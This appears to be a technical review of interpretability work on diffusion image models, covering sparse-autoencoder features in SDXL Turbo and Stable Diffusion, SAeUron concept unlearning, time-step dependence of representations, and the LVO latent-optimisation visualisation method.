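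Each training sample is the activations at one position of a feature map, so a 16 × 16 map with 1,280 channels supplies 256 samples of 1,280 numbers each. The same encoder and decoder are used for every position. The autoencoder receives no coordinates, but the activations can contain information about position. Using a simple linear classifier, Surkov and colleagues recovered a position's row and column from a block's input with 96% to 99% accuracy. Some of the features they found seem to concern location, such as one that fires on the right-hand part of the picture.

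### Features in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo's U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block's contribution in turn, compared the resulting pictures by eye, and picked the four blocks that seemed to matter most: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. They then ran the model for one step on 1.5 million machine-written image captions from the LAION-COCO collection, which gave 384 million training samples per block. Like Lei and Yao, they recorded what a block adds to its input, not its full output.

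Most of Surkov and colleagues' feature images come from dictionaries with 5,120 features and k = 10. These dictionaries reconstruct between 59% (mid.0) and 74% (down.2.1) of the variance in the activations. Because the reconstructions miss the rest, the researchers altered a feature by adding its direction to the original activations instead of replacing them with the reconstruction.

They examined each feature in four ways:

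- A heatmap enlarges the feature's 16 × 16 grid of activations and lays it over the generated picture.
- Top images are the generated pictures with the highest activation, averaged over all positions. The average ranks a picture that the feature covers weakly above one with a single intense spot, if the total is larger. Surkov and colleagues also sampled from the top 5% of the pictures that activate the feature.
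- Activation modulation changes h at every position to h + β · f_i · d_i. With β = −1 this exactly removes the feature's contribution. Surkov and colleagues often show β = −6 and β = 6, so their "off" pictures push well past removal.
- An empty-prompt picture comes from running the model without a prompt and replacing the block's whole contribution with one feature's direction. The strength is k times the feature's usual activation, to make up for the features that are missing.

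Using both heatmaps and top images can correct interpretations based on only one of them. In an image generated from a prompt for a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, the heatmap of one down.2.1 feature covered the suit, which suggests a feature for formal clothes, but the feature's top images showed costumed characters in festive scenes. Another feature's heatmap covered the strings of lights in the background, but its top images included many kinds of party decorations.

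The four blocks differed more in how their features changed a picture than in how similar each feature's top images were. Surkov and colleagues measured this similarity with CLIP, a network that places images and texts with similar content close together. They compared ten pictures from the top 5% for each feature.

| Block | Proposed role | Similarity of top images | Effect of changing a feature |
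|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition | 0.76 | adds or removes whole elements of the scene |
| mid.0 | unclear, perhaps abstract relations | 0.70 | very subtle |
| up.0.0 | local detail | 0.74 | local, and often dependent on the surroundings |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture and style | 0.73 | changes texture or lighting, mostly locally |

Random pictures scored 0.57 on this measure, and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89. The top images of individual neurons in these blocks scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the dictionary helped somewhat. The heatmaps and top images for mid.0 mostly agreed with each other, and several of its features had clear subjects, such as necks or the lower right part of faces. Yet changing these features barely altered the picture. A researcher with only dataset examples would have had little reason to think that mid.0 matters less than the other three blocks.

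*Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project's web page, presents the roles in the table as a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for them is mixed. Users of the model already knew down.2.1 and up.0.1 as the "composition" and "style" blocks. Empty-prompt pictures from up.0.1 support the "style" label, since they scored higher than a set of real texture photographs on CLIP's measure of resemblance to textures. Surkov and colleagues also generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, changing a pig to a bunny, for example. They then took the features that differed most between the two runs and transferred them from one to the other. Features from up.0.1 dominated for changes of colour, material, background and style, and features from up.0.0 dominated for other changes. Few came from down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because that block had strong effects elsewhere.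 Perhaps the prompts were so alike that there was little difference in composition to transfer.

The evidence that up.0.0 and up.0.1 act locally also has a flaw. Surkov and colleagues report that changing these blocks' features affects the region where the features are active more than the rest of the picture. But for up.0.1 at strength −10, the heading of their table puts the average colour change at 26.8 inside that region and 125.0 outside it, so either the heading or the conclusion must be wrong.

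GPT-4o, a model that can describe images, wrote captions for the features of down.2.1, because checking 5,120 features per block by hand takes too long. The captions include "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". On average, a caption's CLIP similarity to its feature's top images was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images. Its similarity to the feature's empty-prompt picture was 0.19, even though GPT-4o had not seen that picture. This suggests that the images that activate a feature in this block usually match the images it produces. The captions for the other three blocks were too poor to use.

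### SAeUron and its dictionary

Surkov and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on a single denoising step, although the features also worked in longer runs. Cywiński and Deja wanted a dictionary for ordinary Stable Diffusion and trained it on activations from all 50 steps of each run. Their method, SAeUron, is meant for unlearning, which here means stopping a model from drawing a chosen style or object. They tested it on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles, 20 objects and its own fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

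To choose layers, Cywiński and Deja bypassed one cross-attention block at a time and checked how the images degraded. Bypassing up_blocks.1.attentions.2 removed almost all of the style. Bypassing up_blocks.1.attentions.1 damaged objects the most, though they remained visible. They call this second block the object block, although its effect on objects differs from that of other blocks only in degree. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of the two blocks, with 20,480 features (16 per channel) and k = 32.

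During training, the top-k rule applied to a whole batch. The autoencoder kept the B × k largest activations across the batch's B samples, so a detailed patch could use more than 32 features and a plain one fewer. The centres of images had more active features than most of the background. The finished dictionaries left 18% of the variance unexplained in the object block and 20% in the style block. The object dictionary still contained dead features, despite the auxiliary term.

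Training uses no labels, so the dictionary does not come with a list of which feature stands for cats. Cywiński and Deja find out by scoring every feature i for a concept c at each time-step t:

score = μ(i, t, D_c) / Σ_j μ(j, t, D_c) − μ(i, t, D_¬c) / Σ_j μ(j, t, D_¬c)

Here D_c contains activations from pictures with the concept, D_¬c contains activations from pictures without it, and μ is the average activation of a feature over one of these sets. A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity, so a feature doesn't score higher just because it is always active. In an invented example, a feature that accounts for 4% of the activity in pictures of cats and 0.5% elsewhere would score 0.035 for "cats". Nearly all features scored close to zero. One feature per time-step was enough to unlearn a style, while unlearning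 an object took 1.9 on average.

To remove the concept, SAeUron changes a selected feature's activation wherever it exceeds the feature's average over the validation data:

f_i → γ_c · μ(i, t, D_c) · f_i

The multiplier γ_c is negative, so the feature's direction enters the layer with the opposite sign rather than just dropping to zero. Cywiński and Deja set γ_c to −1 for all styles but tuned it separately for each object, from −1 for towers to −30 for cats. They call this ablation, but it is closer to steering away from the concept. SAeUron also adds back the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so that part passes through unchanged.

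Image classifiers then checked whether the target had gone and whether everything else had survived:

| Share of pictures | Unlearning a style | Unlearning an object |
|---|---|---|
| Target no longer recognised | 96.8% | 84.2% |
| Other styles, or other objects, still recognised | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Object still recognised, or style still recognised | 98.1% | 76.8% |
| Average | 97.9% | 83.7% |

SAeUron had the best average for styles among the ten methods compared, ahead of the next best at 91.2%. It came second for objects, well behind SalUn at 94.3%. Unlearning an object often damaged the style too, which suggests that the selected features, or the large multipliers, affected more than the object.

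In another test, Cywiński and Deja tried to identify the object in a picture from feature activations alone, by comparing them with the five most similar examples. They took the activations from the run without the prompt, so the prompt's wording could not reveal the object. The selected features did well at most time-steps, but the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than the 5% expected from guessing. A feature can evidently carry information about an object without being a feature for that object, so success in this test is weak evidence that a feature is monosemantic.

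LVO uses the dictionary for up_blocks.1.attentions.1. Szokalski and Modrzejewski did not train a sparse autoencoder, and they say they chose this layer partly because one already existed for it. Cywiński and Deja had released their code and trained weights, so the later project did not need almost 28 hours of training on one graphics card or storage for all the recorded activations. Because a single dictionary covers the whole denoising run, feature 9984 has the same encoder row and the same direction at t = 61 and t = 301, so its visualisations at different time-steps can be compared as images of the same unit. Kim and colleagues, whose earlier work Cywiński and Deja cite, had trained a separate autoencoder for each time-step, so their feature numbers do not correspond across time-steps.

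LVO also inherits the dictionary's limits. All the training pictures came from simple prompts about 20 kinds of object. When Cywiński and Deja trained a dictionary on only 25 of the 50 styles, SAeUron removed those styles in 99.8% of cases but the unseen ones in only 51%. Some of what the dictionary learns carries over to new material, but a concept that is rare or absent in the benchmark may have no feature of its own, and then no visualisation method applied to this dictionary can reveal it.

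### What excites a feature and what it causes

Steering a single SAE feature means adding its direction to the layer at every position while the model generates a picture:

F_t ← F_t + λ · d_i

F_t is the layer's feature map at time-step t, and λ sets the steering strength. In the invented example above, steering feature 1 with λ = 10 adds (6, 8, 0) to the three channels, whatever the picture contains. Cywiński and Deja set λ to a multiple of the feature's average activation for a concept. When the prompt was empty, steering their style features produced pictures in the corresponding styles. Szokalski and Modrzejewski set λ to a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the training data. They later use their steered pictures as starting images for LVO.

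Samplers amplify the difference between the runs with and without the prompt, so a direction added to both runs largely cancels out. Surkov and colleagues saw this in SDXL, where a feature for tiger texture had no visible effect when they added it to both runs. Adding it only to the run with the prompt worked, and also subtracting it from the run without the prompt worked best. If a steered picture looks unremarkable, the reason may therefore be how the researcher applied the feature rather than what the feature does.

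Successfully steering a feature doesn't show what activates it in ordinary use. The feature's activation depends on its encoder row and on all the layers before it, which turn the noisy latent, the time-step and the prompt into h. Steering bypasses those layers and sets the feature's contribution by hand, so the result depends only on the direction d_i and the layers that follow. For example, a feature could respond to beaches but make the picture bluer when steered. Calling it a "blue" feature would describe its effect but misidentify what activates it. Activation modulation is a little closer to normal operation because it changes a feature only where the feature is already active, but it also shows only effects.

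Dataset examples give evidence about what causes a feature to fire, but they show everything that was present without identifying which part mattered. A heatmap helps narrow the cause down to a region, though the cause may lie partly outside it, because activations at one position also reflect other parts of the picture. At a high time-step, the network's input is mostly noise, so the finished picture may contain things that did not yet exist when the feature fired. Cywiński and Deja reduce this problem by laying their heatmaps over the network's estimate of the clean picture at that time-step.

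The dataset is the other limit, since no ranking can separate things that always appear together in it. Choosing the examples by concept makes this worse. Cywiński and Deja selected features for rabbits, then had GPT-4o describe them from pictures of rabbits. It reported rabbits' faces and ears, which fits the selection, but those pictures can't show whether the same features also fire for cats.

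Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe a feature, number 9984, that they could not interpret from dataset examples or steering. The examples had no object or texture in common, and steering produced generic pictures with no consistent structure. They interpreted it as a feature for diagonal composition only after LVO produced diagonal strokes, and could then see the diagonal in the dataset examples too. This agreement is some evidence for their interpretation, but it is weaker than if someone had named the diagonal from the examples first, because a person told to look for a diagonal can find one in many pictures.

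## What the network represents early and late in denoising, 2022 to 2025

A feature in SAeUron's dictionary keeps the same direction throughout denoising, but it may respond to different things at t = 900 and t = 100 because the network's input changes so much in between. Several studies provide evidence on how large this effect is, though most tracked whole layers or dictionaries rather than single units.

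### Layout before detail

Diffusion models settle a picture's broad arrangement before its details. Ho and colleagues saw this order in their own models, and Wang (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, found it in several others, including Stable Diffusion. Disturbing a run early also tended to change the picture's content more than disturbing it late. *Resolution Chromatography of Diffusion Models* (2024) tracks how the network's estimate of the clean image changes between time-steps. These changes shift from low to high spatial frequencies as t approaches 0.

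The explanation is that noise hides fine detail first. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, whereas the waves that make up a photograph get weaker as their frequency rises. Take one such wave, let λ be the variance of its strength across images, and suppose for simplicity that the strength follows a bell curve. The best possible estimate from the noisy data then recovers this share of the variance:

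ᾱ_t λ / (ᾱ_t λ + 1 − ᾱ_t)

In photographs, a wave of ten times the frequency has roughly a hundredth of the variance. With the β values of Ho and colleagues and invented variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, the shares are:

| Wave | Variance λ | t = 100 | t = 500 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Ten times finer | 1 | 90% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| A hundred times finer | 0.01 | 8% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

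Halfway through the time-steps, an ideal network could recover most of the coarse wave but almost none of the finest one. *TIDE* (2025) studies sparse autoencoders in a diffusion transformer, a denoising network without the U-Net's shape. It explains the order of generation in similar terms and reports the same order in the autoencoders' features.

*DreamWalk* (2024) cautions that the pixel analysis does not directly apply to Stable Diffusion, since a latent is not simply a small photograph. In practice, the model still worked from coarse to fine. When DreamWalk's method started pushing a picture towards a painter's style only late in the run, the layout changed least and the style appeared in subtle effects, such as the smooth texture of oil paint.

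Generation starts from pure noise, so any layout has to come from the prompt and the noise. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) describes a model that improves the starting noise, mostly by adding small low-frequency components that depend on the prompt and act as a first layout for the picture. Perhaps ordinary starting noise also contains accidental coarse patterns that the network can build on.

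### Dictionaries for three stages of denoising

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, looked for representations of image layout inside the network. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4, a close relative of version 1.5, for 50 steps and recorded activations near the start, in the middle and at the end. For each of the three time-steps, they trained separate sparse autoencoders on three attention blocks, one each from the down stage, the middle and the up stage. The up-stage block, up_blocks.1.attentions.0, comes just before the attention block LVO examines. They trained each autoencoder, which had 5,120 features, on activations from 200,000 prompts.

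To label the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts. Automatic tools named the objects in each finished picture and drew a mask around each one. A feature received an object's name if its active area and the object's mask had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. The IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a feature is active at 60 positions, a dog covers 50 and the two share 40, the IoU is 40/70, or 0.57, so the feature is labelled "dog".

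The masks always come from the finished picture, so a "dog" feature in the dictionary for the first step is one that fires where a dog will later appear, even though the latent at that step is almost pure noise.

Tinaz and colleagues used these labels to predict the layout before the picture exists. At each position, they represented the labels of the most active features as Word2Vec vectors, which lie close together for words with related meanings. The predicted mask for "dog" consisted of the positions whose vector was close enough to that of "dog". On 5,000 new prompts, features from the middle block at the first step predicted the final masks with an average IoU of about 0.26.

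For two masks of equal size, an IoU of 0.26 means about 41% of each lies inside the other. This is a rough match, and some of the overlap may not depend on the particular picture, since a blob in the centre would overlap with many objects. But the network's estimate of the clean picture shows nothing recognisable at that step, so the activations contain information about the layout before the output does.

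Accuracy improved up to the middle of the run and then levelled off. Tinaz and colleagues partly attributed this to their automatic masks, which were often less accurate than the late predictions. The up-stage block gave the best predictions and the middle block the worst, probably because its grid is only 8 × 8.

Features also became more specific. A score for how closely a feature's labels cluster in meaning rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.664 at the last, while the average similarity between different features fell from 0.433 to 0.344. In one late prediction, the mask for a church left out the doors and windows, perhaps because more specific features were active there.

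### Moving objects and changing styles

Features can predict a layout without influencing it, so Tinaz and colleagues also steered them. To move an object, they took the directions of all features labelled with that object, added them in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a single feature's direction everywhere. They did this in the middle block during the first 40%, the next 40% or the final 20% of the denoising range.

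A segmentation model checked whether the object's centre ended up in the chosen quarter, for ten kinds of object. The style test used features for cartoons, sea and sand, and paintings. A picture counted as a success if CLIP rated it as more similar to the feature's labels than before. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, with 0 for identical ones.

| Measure | Early | Middle | Final |
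|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the chosen quarter (25% by chance) | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Picture closer to the target style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| Average gain in CLIP similarity | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Change in the picture (LPIPS) | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

Interventions could move objects early in denoising but hardly at all later. One middle-stage attempt to put a book in the top left turned a teacup there into a book but left the large book where it was. Style steering worked best in the middle stage. Early on, it rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style, and at the end it changed only small details of texture. The 78% for the final stage overstates the effect because the test counts any gain in similarity, however small.

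Tinaz and colleagues also used different steering strengths at each stage. To move objects, they set the strength to 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The weaker settings might account for some of the later failures, although the middle-stage setting was already strong enough to distort the picture. Early steering needed a large setting, perhaps because skip connections carry information around the middle block.

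The experiment shows that the same kind of intervention has different effects at different stages. It can't show whether a single unit changes meaning, because each time-step has its own dictionary. Tinaz and colleagues found early and late counterparts for their three style features by matching the most similar labels. The cartoon feature is number 1722 in all three dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the dictionaries are related, for example because training started from the same random weights. But matching by label can't reveal a change in meaning, because it picks the feature whose meaning is most similar.

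### Information by layer and time-step

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) measured how much a small classifier can learn from a layer's activations. They added the amount of noise for a chosen time-step to real photographs, fed them to several diffusion models with an empty prompt, and trained the classifier to name what each photograph showed. One test used the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, whose classes are breeds of cat and dog. The models included DeepFloyd-IF, which works on pixels.

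| Model and layer | Accuracy at t = 25 | Accuracy at t = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, middle block | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, up_blocks.1 | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| DeepFloyd-IF, middle block | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepFloyd-IF, second up block | 84.1% | 76.1% |

In Stable Diffusion, results differed by almost 19 percentage points between layers and by about two between time-steps. The better layer is the output of up_blocks.1, the block that contains LVO's main layer. The pixel model lost seven or eight points between the same two time-steps. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because each denoising step changes the content more in pixel space, but the models also differ in their training data and image resolution.

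The best layer and time-step depended on the task. Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each layer and measured how much the class numbers varied among the ten photographs that most activated a feature, so a lower score means a purer feature. At t = 25, the middle block scored 9.35 and up_blocks.1 scored 21.33 on Caltech-101, a dataset of very different objects such as ships and elephants. The middle block scored best on Caltech-101 at t = 200, with 8.17, while up_blocks.1 scored best on pets at t = 25, with 8.59. Rough shape is probably enough to tell a ship from an elephant, whereas telling two breeds of dog apart takes finer detail.

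This purity score is crude because the class numbers are arbitrary. Ten photographs drawn at random from the 37 breeds in the pet dataset would score about 10, so even the best pet score implies that the features are rather mixed on average.

The small effect of the time-step in Stable Diffusion doesn't show that its units are stable, because Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier for every time-step. If every channel in the layer swapped its role with another between t = 25 and t = 200, a retrained classifier could do just as well. They also tested nothing above t = 500, which leaves out the early part of generation, when Tinaz and colleagues could still move objects.

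### Evidence for stable features

Reusing one dictionary at many time-steps is a better test of whether features stay the same. Surkov and colleagues took dictionaries trained on single-step SDXL Turbo and applied them, without further training, to four-step runs of the same model and 20-step runs of SDXL. The dictionaries allowed 160 active features per position, and the test used 100 pictures.

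Surkov and colleagues plot the explained variance over the denoising steps and report that it stayed high throughout. In the original single-step setting, dictionaries with only 20 active features explained 67% to 79% of the variance, depending on the block. A dictionary that combines up to 160 directions can fit many kinds of activation, so good reconstruction is only modest evidence that each direction keeps its meaning.

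They also compared the lists of feature activations at neighbouring steps, using cosine similarity. The similarity rose quickly at the start and then remained high for most of the run. But comparing only neighbouring steps can miss a gradual change. If each pair of neighbours had a similarity of 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees, five such turns in the same direction would add up to about 90 degrees, and the first and last lists would have nothing in common. A few generic features that are always strongly active could also keep the similarity high while the more specific ones changed.

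Steering provides more direct evidence. Surkov and colleagues added features such as tiger texture, beards and ears during different parts of 25-step SDXL runs. Some interventions lasted five steps, while others started progressively later and continued to the end. Features from the single-step dictionary still had recognisable effects in these longer runs. Late starts preserved more of the original picture, and features from up.0.1, the "style" block, began to work later than those from down.2.1, the "composition" block. These judgements were made by eye, but they fit the order Tinaz and colleagues found. A feature can apparently keep the same kind of effect but show it only during a limited period.

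Lei and Yao measured stability over longer stretches using the dictionary they trained for SDXL. They picked the ten features most closely associated with a concept, then repeated the selection with a different range of time-steps. The overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features in either list, averaged 0.735 over eight concepts, or between eight and nine features in common. Changing the seed reduced the overlap to 0.525, or about seven in common, so the seed mattered more than the time-steps. However, their autoencoder receives the time-step as an input and includes a component designed to make features comparable over time, so some of this stability comes from its design.

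Later work on Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggests why studies have found evidence for both stability and change. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded the middle block's contribution at six time-steps from t = 981 to t = 1. A linear formula that predicted each set of activations from the previous one explained 67% of the variance. Much of the content therefore carries over between time-steps about 200 apart, and about a third is new or changes in ways the formula can't capture.

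But activations can be predictable without staying in the same directions. Assuming no change between time-steps worked substantially worse than using the fitted formula. Some of that gap would arise even if the activations only grew less similar, but the network may also move information from one direction to another. A feature with a fixed direction could then stop capturing its content even though the layer still contained it.

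### Three kinds of dependence on the time-step

Saying that a unit "changes over time" can mean that it fires more or less often, responds to something different, or affects the picture differently when it fires. Each of these can change without the others. A hypothetical beach feature might be active in 2% of runs at t = 900 and 10% at t = 100, yet fire only for beaches at both time-steps. It might instead fire equally often at both but respond to any wide horizontal band early on and to sandy texture later. Or it might respond to beaches throughout, while steering it moves the horizon early on and only tints the sand near the end.

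The studies measure different parts of this:

| Study | Same units across time-steps | How often units fire | What they fire for | What their firing does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinaz and colleagues | no, separate dictionaries | not compared | object labels at three time-steps | steering at three stages |
| Kim and colleagues | no, separate dictionaries | not compared | purity of the top photographs | not tested |
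| Surkov and colleagues | yes | indirectly, by overlap between neighbouring steps | not compared across time-steps | steering in time windows, judged by eye |
| Lei and Yao | yes | activity for chosen concepts | overlap of the top features for a concept | concept removal, not compared by time-step |
| Cywiński and Deja | yes | not the main aim | scores for chosen concepts at each time-step | concept removal over the whole run |

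The strongest evidence concerns the effect on the picture, which clearly depends on the stage of denoising. There is much less evidence on whether a single unit responds to different things at different stages. Cywiński and Deja come closest to testing this, because they score the same feature for a concept at every time-step, but a score for "cats" can't reveal a response to something nobody labelled. To choose time-steps for LVO, Szokalski and Modrzejewski count how often a unit fires, but a unit can fire more often without responding to anything new.

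At high t, dataset examples can leave it unclear what a feature responds to. Suppose that a feature's top examples all show furry animals, whether the researcher ranks them by its activation at t = 900 or at t = 100. At t = 100, the latent contains enough detail for the feature to respond to fur. At t = 900, noise hides any fur, so the feature must respond to something that predicts it, such as a coarse shape in the latent or the word "dog" in the prompt. The finished pictures would look the same in both rankings, so they would not show this difference. Optimising an input at each time-step could show it, provided that the optimiser uses the noise level the network was trained on at that time-step.

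## Optimising a latent at a chosen time-step, May 2026

LVO is activation maximisation with the time-step held fixed. Szokalski and Modrzejewski picked one unit in the U-Net and one time-step, then adjusted a latent until the unit activated strongly. They used UnlearnCanvas's fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, from which Cywiński and Deja also collected activations for their dictionary.

### The loop

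A reader could implement one visualisation as follows:

1. Choose a unit i and a time-step t at which it is often active.
2. Make a starting image by steering the unit, and encode it. The result is the latent z, an array of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers.
3. Shift, rotate and rescale z slightly at random.
4. Draw fresh noise ε and mix it with the latent: z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.
5. Run the U-Net once on z_t, with t and a text condition c, and record the unit's activation. For an SAE feature, pass the layer's activations through the sparse autoencoder's encoder first.
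6. Subtract the penalties, and backpropagate from the result to z.
7. Weaken the high frequencies in the gradient, and let the optimiser Adam update z.
8. Repeat from the third step until z has had 100 updates, then decode z into an image.

Put together from these parts, the objective is

z* = argmax { E_ε[ a_i(√ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t, c) ] − R(z) }

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, and R(z) is a weighted sum of penalties that keep the latent smooth and within the decoder's usual range. E_ε is the average over all possible noise draws. The program uses a single draw for each update instead of computing this average, and the draws partly average out over the run. LVO also allows the noise to be switched off, in which case the first argument of a_i is just z.

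Szokalski and Modrzejewski do not say whether the random transformations come before or after the noise. Transforming first seems safer, because rotating or rescaling an array averages neighbouring values, which would weaken any noise already in it. An implementation can stop the forward pass at the unit's layer, since nothing later in the network affects a_i.

They set Adam's learning rate to 0.05, and a run takes about a minute on one A100 data-centre graphics card. Adam changes each entry of the latent by roughly the learning rate per update if the entry's gradient keeps the same sign, and by less if the sign keeps changing. An entry can therefore move by about 5 over 100 updates. Most entries of an ordinary latent lie between −3 and 3, so a run can replace the starting image almost entirely if the gradients are consistent enough. Entries with erratic gradients stay close to their starting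 values.

LVO backpropagates through only one U-Net run. It treats the U-Net at time-step t as a fixed function from a latent to an activation, much as earlier researchers treated a classifier as a function from an image to an activation. The loop does not use the chain of dozens of U-Net runs that usually generates a picture. Optimising the starting noise of such a chain would require backpropagating through every run.

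This makes the method computationally feasible, but it also limits what we can conclude from an image. Each image applies to one unit at one time-step, so a visualisation at t = 301 is no evidence about the same unit at t = 61. The decoded image shows the clean latent z, not the noisy mixture that entered the network. The optimisation loop also doesn't check whether the sampler would ever reach a latent like z_t, so the input it finds may be quite unlike the inputs that excite the unit during image generation.

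### Latents instead of pixels

A program could optimise pixels, as is done for classifiers, and run the encoder at every update. However, Szokalski and Modrzejewski found that backpropagation through the autoencoder was roughly ten times slower in their set-up.

Their other reason is the checkerboard pattern that strided convolutions add to a gradient. They attribute much of it to the decoder's convolutions, which is a little odd because a gradient going from the U-Net to the pixels passes through the encoder, but the argument works just as well for the encoder. The encoder halves the resolution three times, from 512 to 64, and the U-Net's down stage halves it three more times, from 64 to 8. Stable Diffusion uses a strided convolution for each halving, so optimising the latent removes three of the six. The other three remain on the path to any unit in the up stage, including those in up_blocks.1.attentions.1,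 and LVO still needs regularisers to deal with their effects.

Optimising a latent can push it to values that no encoded image contains, which the decoder turns into glaring, overexposed colours. Unlike pixels, the entries of a latent have no fixed minimum or maximum, so only a penalty can keep them from reaching values such as 10.

### Activity profiles and peaks

Stable Diffusion has 1,000 time-steps, and LVO makes five images per unit at each time-step it examines, one from each of five starting images. If each image takes a minute, covering every time-step would take 83 hours per unit. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore visualise a unit only at the time-steps where it is most often prominent, up to a maximum of three, which would take at most 15 minutes.

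To find these, they ran the model on the UnlearnCanvas training set, with five images per prompt, and recorded the 20 most active units at every time-step. A unit's activity at time-step t is

A_i(t) = (pictures in which unit i is among the top 20 at t) / (all pictures)

They calculated it separately for raw channels and for SAE features. The list of A_i(t) over all recorded time-steps is the unit's activity profile. This first stage, which needs several graphics cards, used more computation than any other part of the pipeline. The whole study, including every test of settings, took about 12 hours on eight A100s.

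The next stage is to find the peaks of the profile with find_peaks, a function from the Python library SciPy. Szokalski and Modrzejewski require peaks to lie at least 100 time-steps apart and keep the three highest. Suppose that a feature's profile, computed from 1,000 pictures, has five local maxima:

| Time-step | Pictures with the feature in the top 20 | Activity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 120 | 0.12 | kept |
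| 121 | 90 | 0.09 | dropped, because it is only 60 time-steps from a higher peak |
| 301 | 150 | 0.15 | kept |
| 481 | 40 | 0.04 | dropped, because three higher peaks remain |
| 701 | 60 | 0.06 | kept |

LVO would visualise this invented feature at t = 61, 301 and 701, with five images for each time-step. An activity of 0.06 is well above an equal share. Each picture has exactly 20 places, so if all 20,480 SAE features shared them equally, each would have an activity of about 0.001. For the layer's 1,280 raw channels, the equal share would be about 0.016.

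Because the top 20 has a fixed number of places, activity measures a feature's rank among the others, not how strongly it fires. A feature can gain a peak because the activations of other features have fallen. A feature whose activations are always small may never enter the top 20, even on the pictures that activate it most, and so have no peaks to visualise. The optimiser may also be able to push a feature further at a time-step other than its most active peak, as it did for one feature in the study.

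A unit's activity also doesn't show whether its meaning changes, since it can fire equally often for different things early and late. Szokalski and Modrzejewski use the peaks to choose time-steps for a limited number of images, then compare the images from different peaks to see whether the unit plays a different part early and late. They could still miss different behaviour between the peaks.

The peaks that Szokalski and Modrzejewski report for the main layer take 15 different values between 1 and 641, all of which fit the grid of a 50-step sampler. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule called "leading", which starts from time-step 1 and goes up at equal intervals, so 50 steps give 1, 21, 41 and so on up to 981. *Timestep Rescheduling in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted rule, and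 the dictionary also comes from 50-step runs. The only time-steps in the study that don't fit this grid are t = 50 and t = 200, which appear in tests on an earlier layer and look hand-picked. Szokalski and Modrzejewski do not state the number of steps, so the 50-step sampler is an inference.

If this is right, a profile has 50 points rather than 1,000, and the minimum spacing of 100 time-steps between peaks equals five points. Anyone reimplementing the method needs this conversion because find_peaks measures distance in array entries. The function only accepts a peak that has a lower value on both sides, so it never returns the first entry of an array. Yet t = 1, the lowest time-step on the grid, is among the reported peaks. The implementation may have added a zero before the first entry, which would be harmless, or it may have stored the profile as 1,000 entries with zeros at the time-steps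 that the sampler skips. In the second case, every recorded time-step would count as a peak, and the procedure would select the highest values at least 100 time-steps apart, whether or not they were true local maxima.

### How much noise belongs to a time-step

The fourth step of the loop, schedule-matched noise, is the main difference between LVO and activation maximisation in a classifier. Before every forward pass, it brings the noise in the latent back to the level used for time-step t in the U-Net's training.

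The right amount of noise depends on the model's β values. Lin and colleagues give the schedule for Stable Diffusion. Counting time-steps from 0 to 999, it is

β_t = (√0.00085 · (1 − t/999) + √0.012 · t/999)²

so β rises from 0.00085 to 0.012. For t = 61, ᾱ_t is the product of 62 factors (1 − β). The 62 values of β add up to about 0.062, and since all of them are small, the product is close to e^(−0.062), or 0.94. Its square root, 0.969, is the weight on the latent. The weight on the noise is √(1 − 0.94), or 0.245. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, in which the last column assumes a latent with a variance of 1:

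| Time-step | Weight on the latent, √ᾱ_t | Weight on the noise, √(1 − ᾱ_t) | Noise as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.041 | 0.2% |
| 41 | 0.980 | 0.198 | 4% |
| 61 | 0.969 | 0.245 | 6% |
| 161 | 0.901 | 0.433 | 19% |
| 301 | 0.767 | 0.641 | 41% |
| 621 | 0.376 | 0.927 | 86% |
| 999 | 0.068 | 0.998 | 99.5% |

Lin and colleagues count time-steps from 1 in their formulas, and it is not certain whether LVO does too. Counting from 1 would make the noise weight 0.029 at t = 1 and change the other weights by less than 0.003.

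Stable Diffusion's schedule adds noise more slowly than the one Ho and colleagues used. Halfway through the time-steps, the latent still has a weight of 0.53, compared with 0.28 in their model, and some of it remains even at the last time-step. Lin and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because the model learns to rely on the overall brightness of the remaining latent and then tends to generate pictures of medium brightness. In LVO, the optimiser can therefore influence the unit at any time-step, though only faintly at the highest ones.

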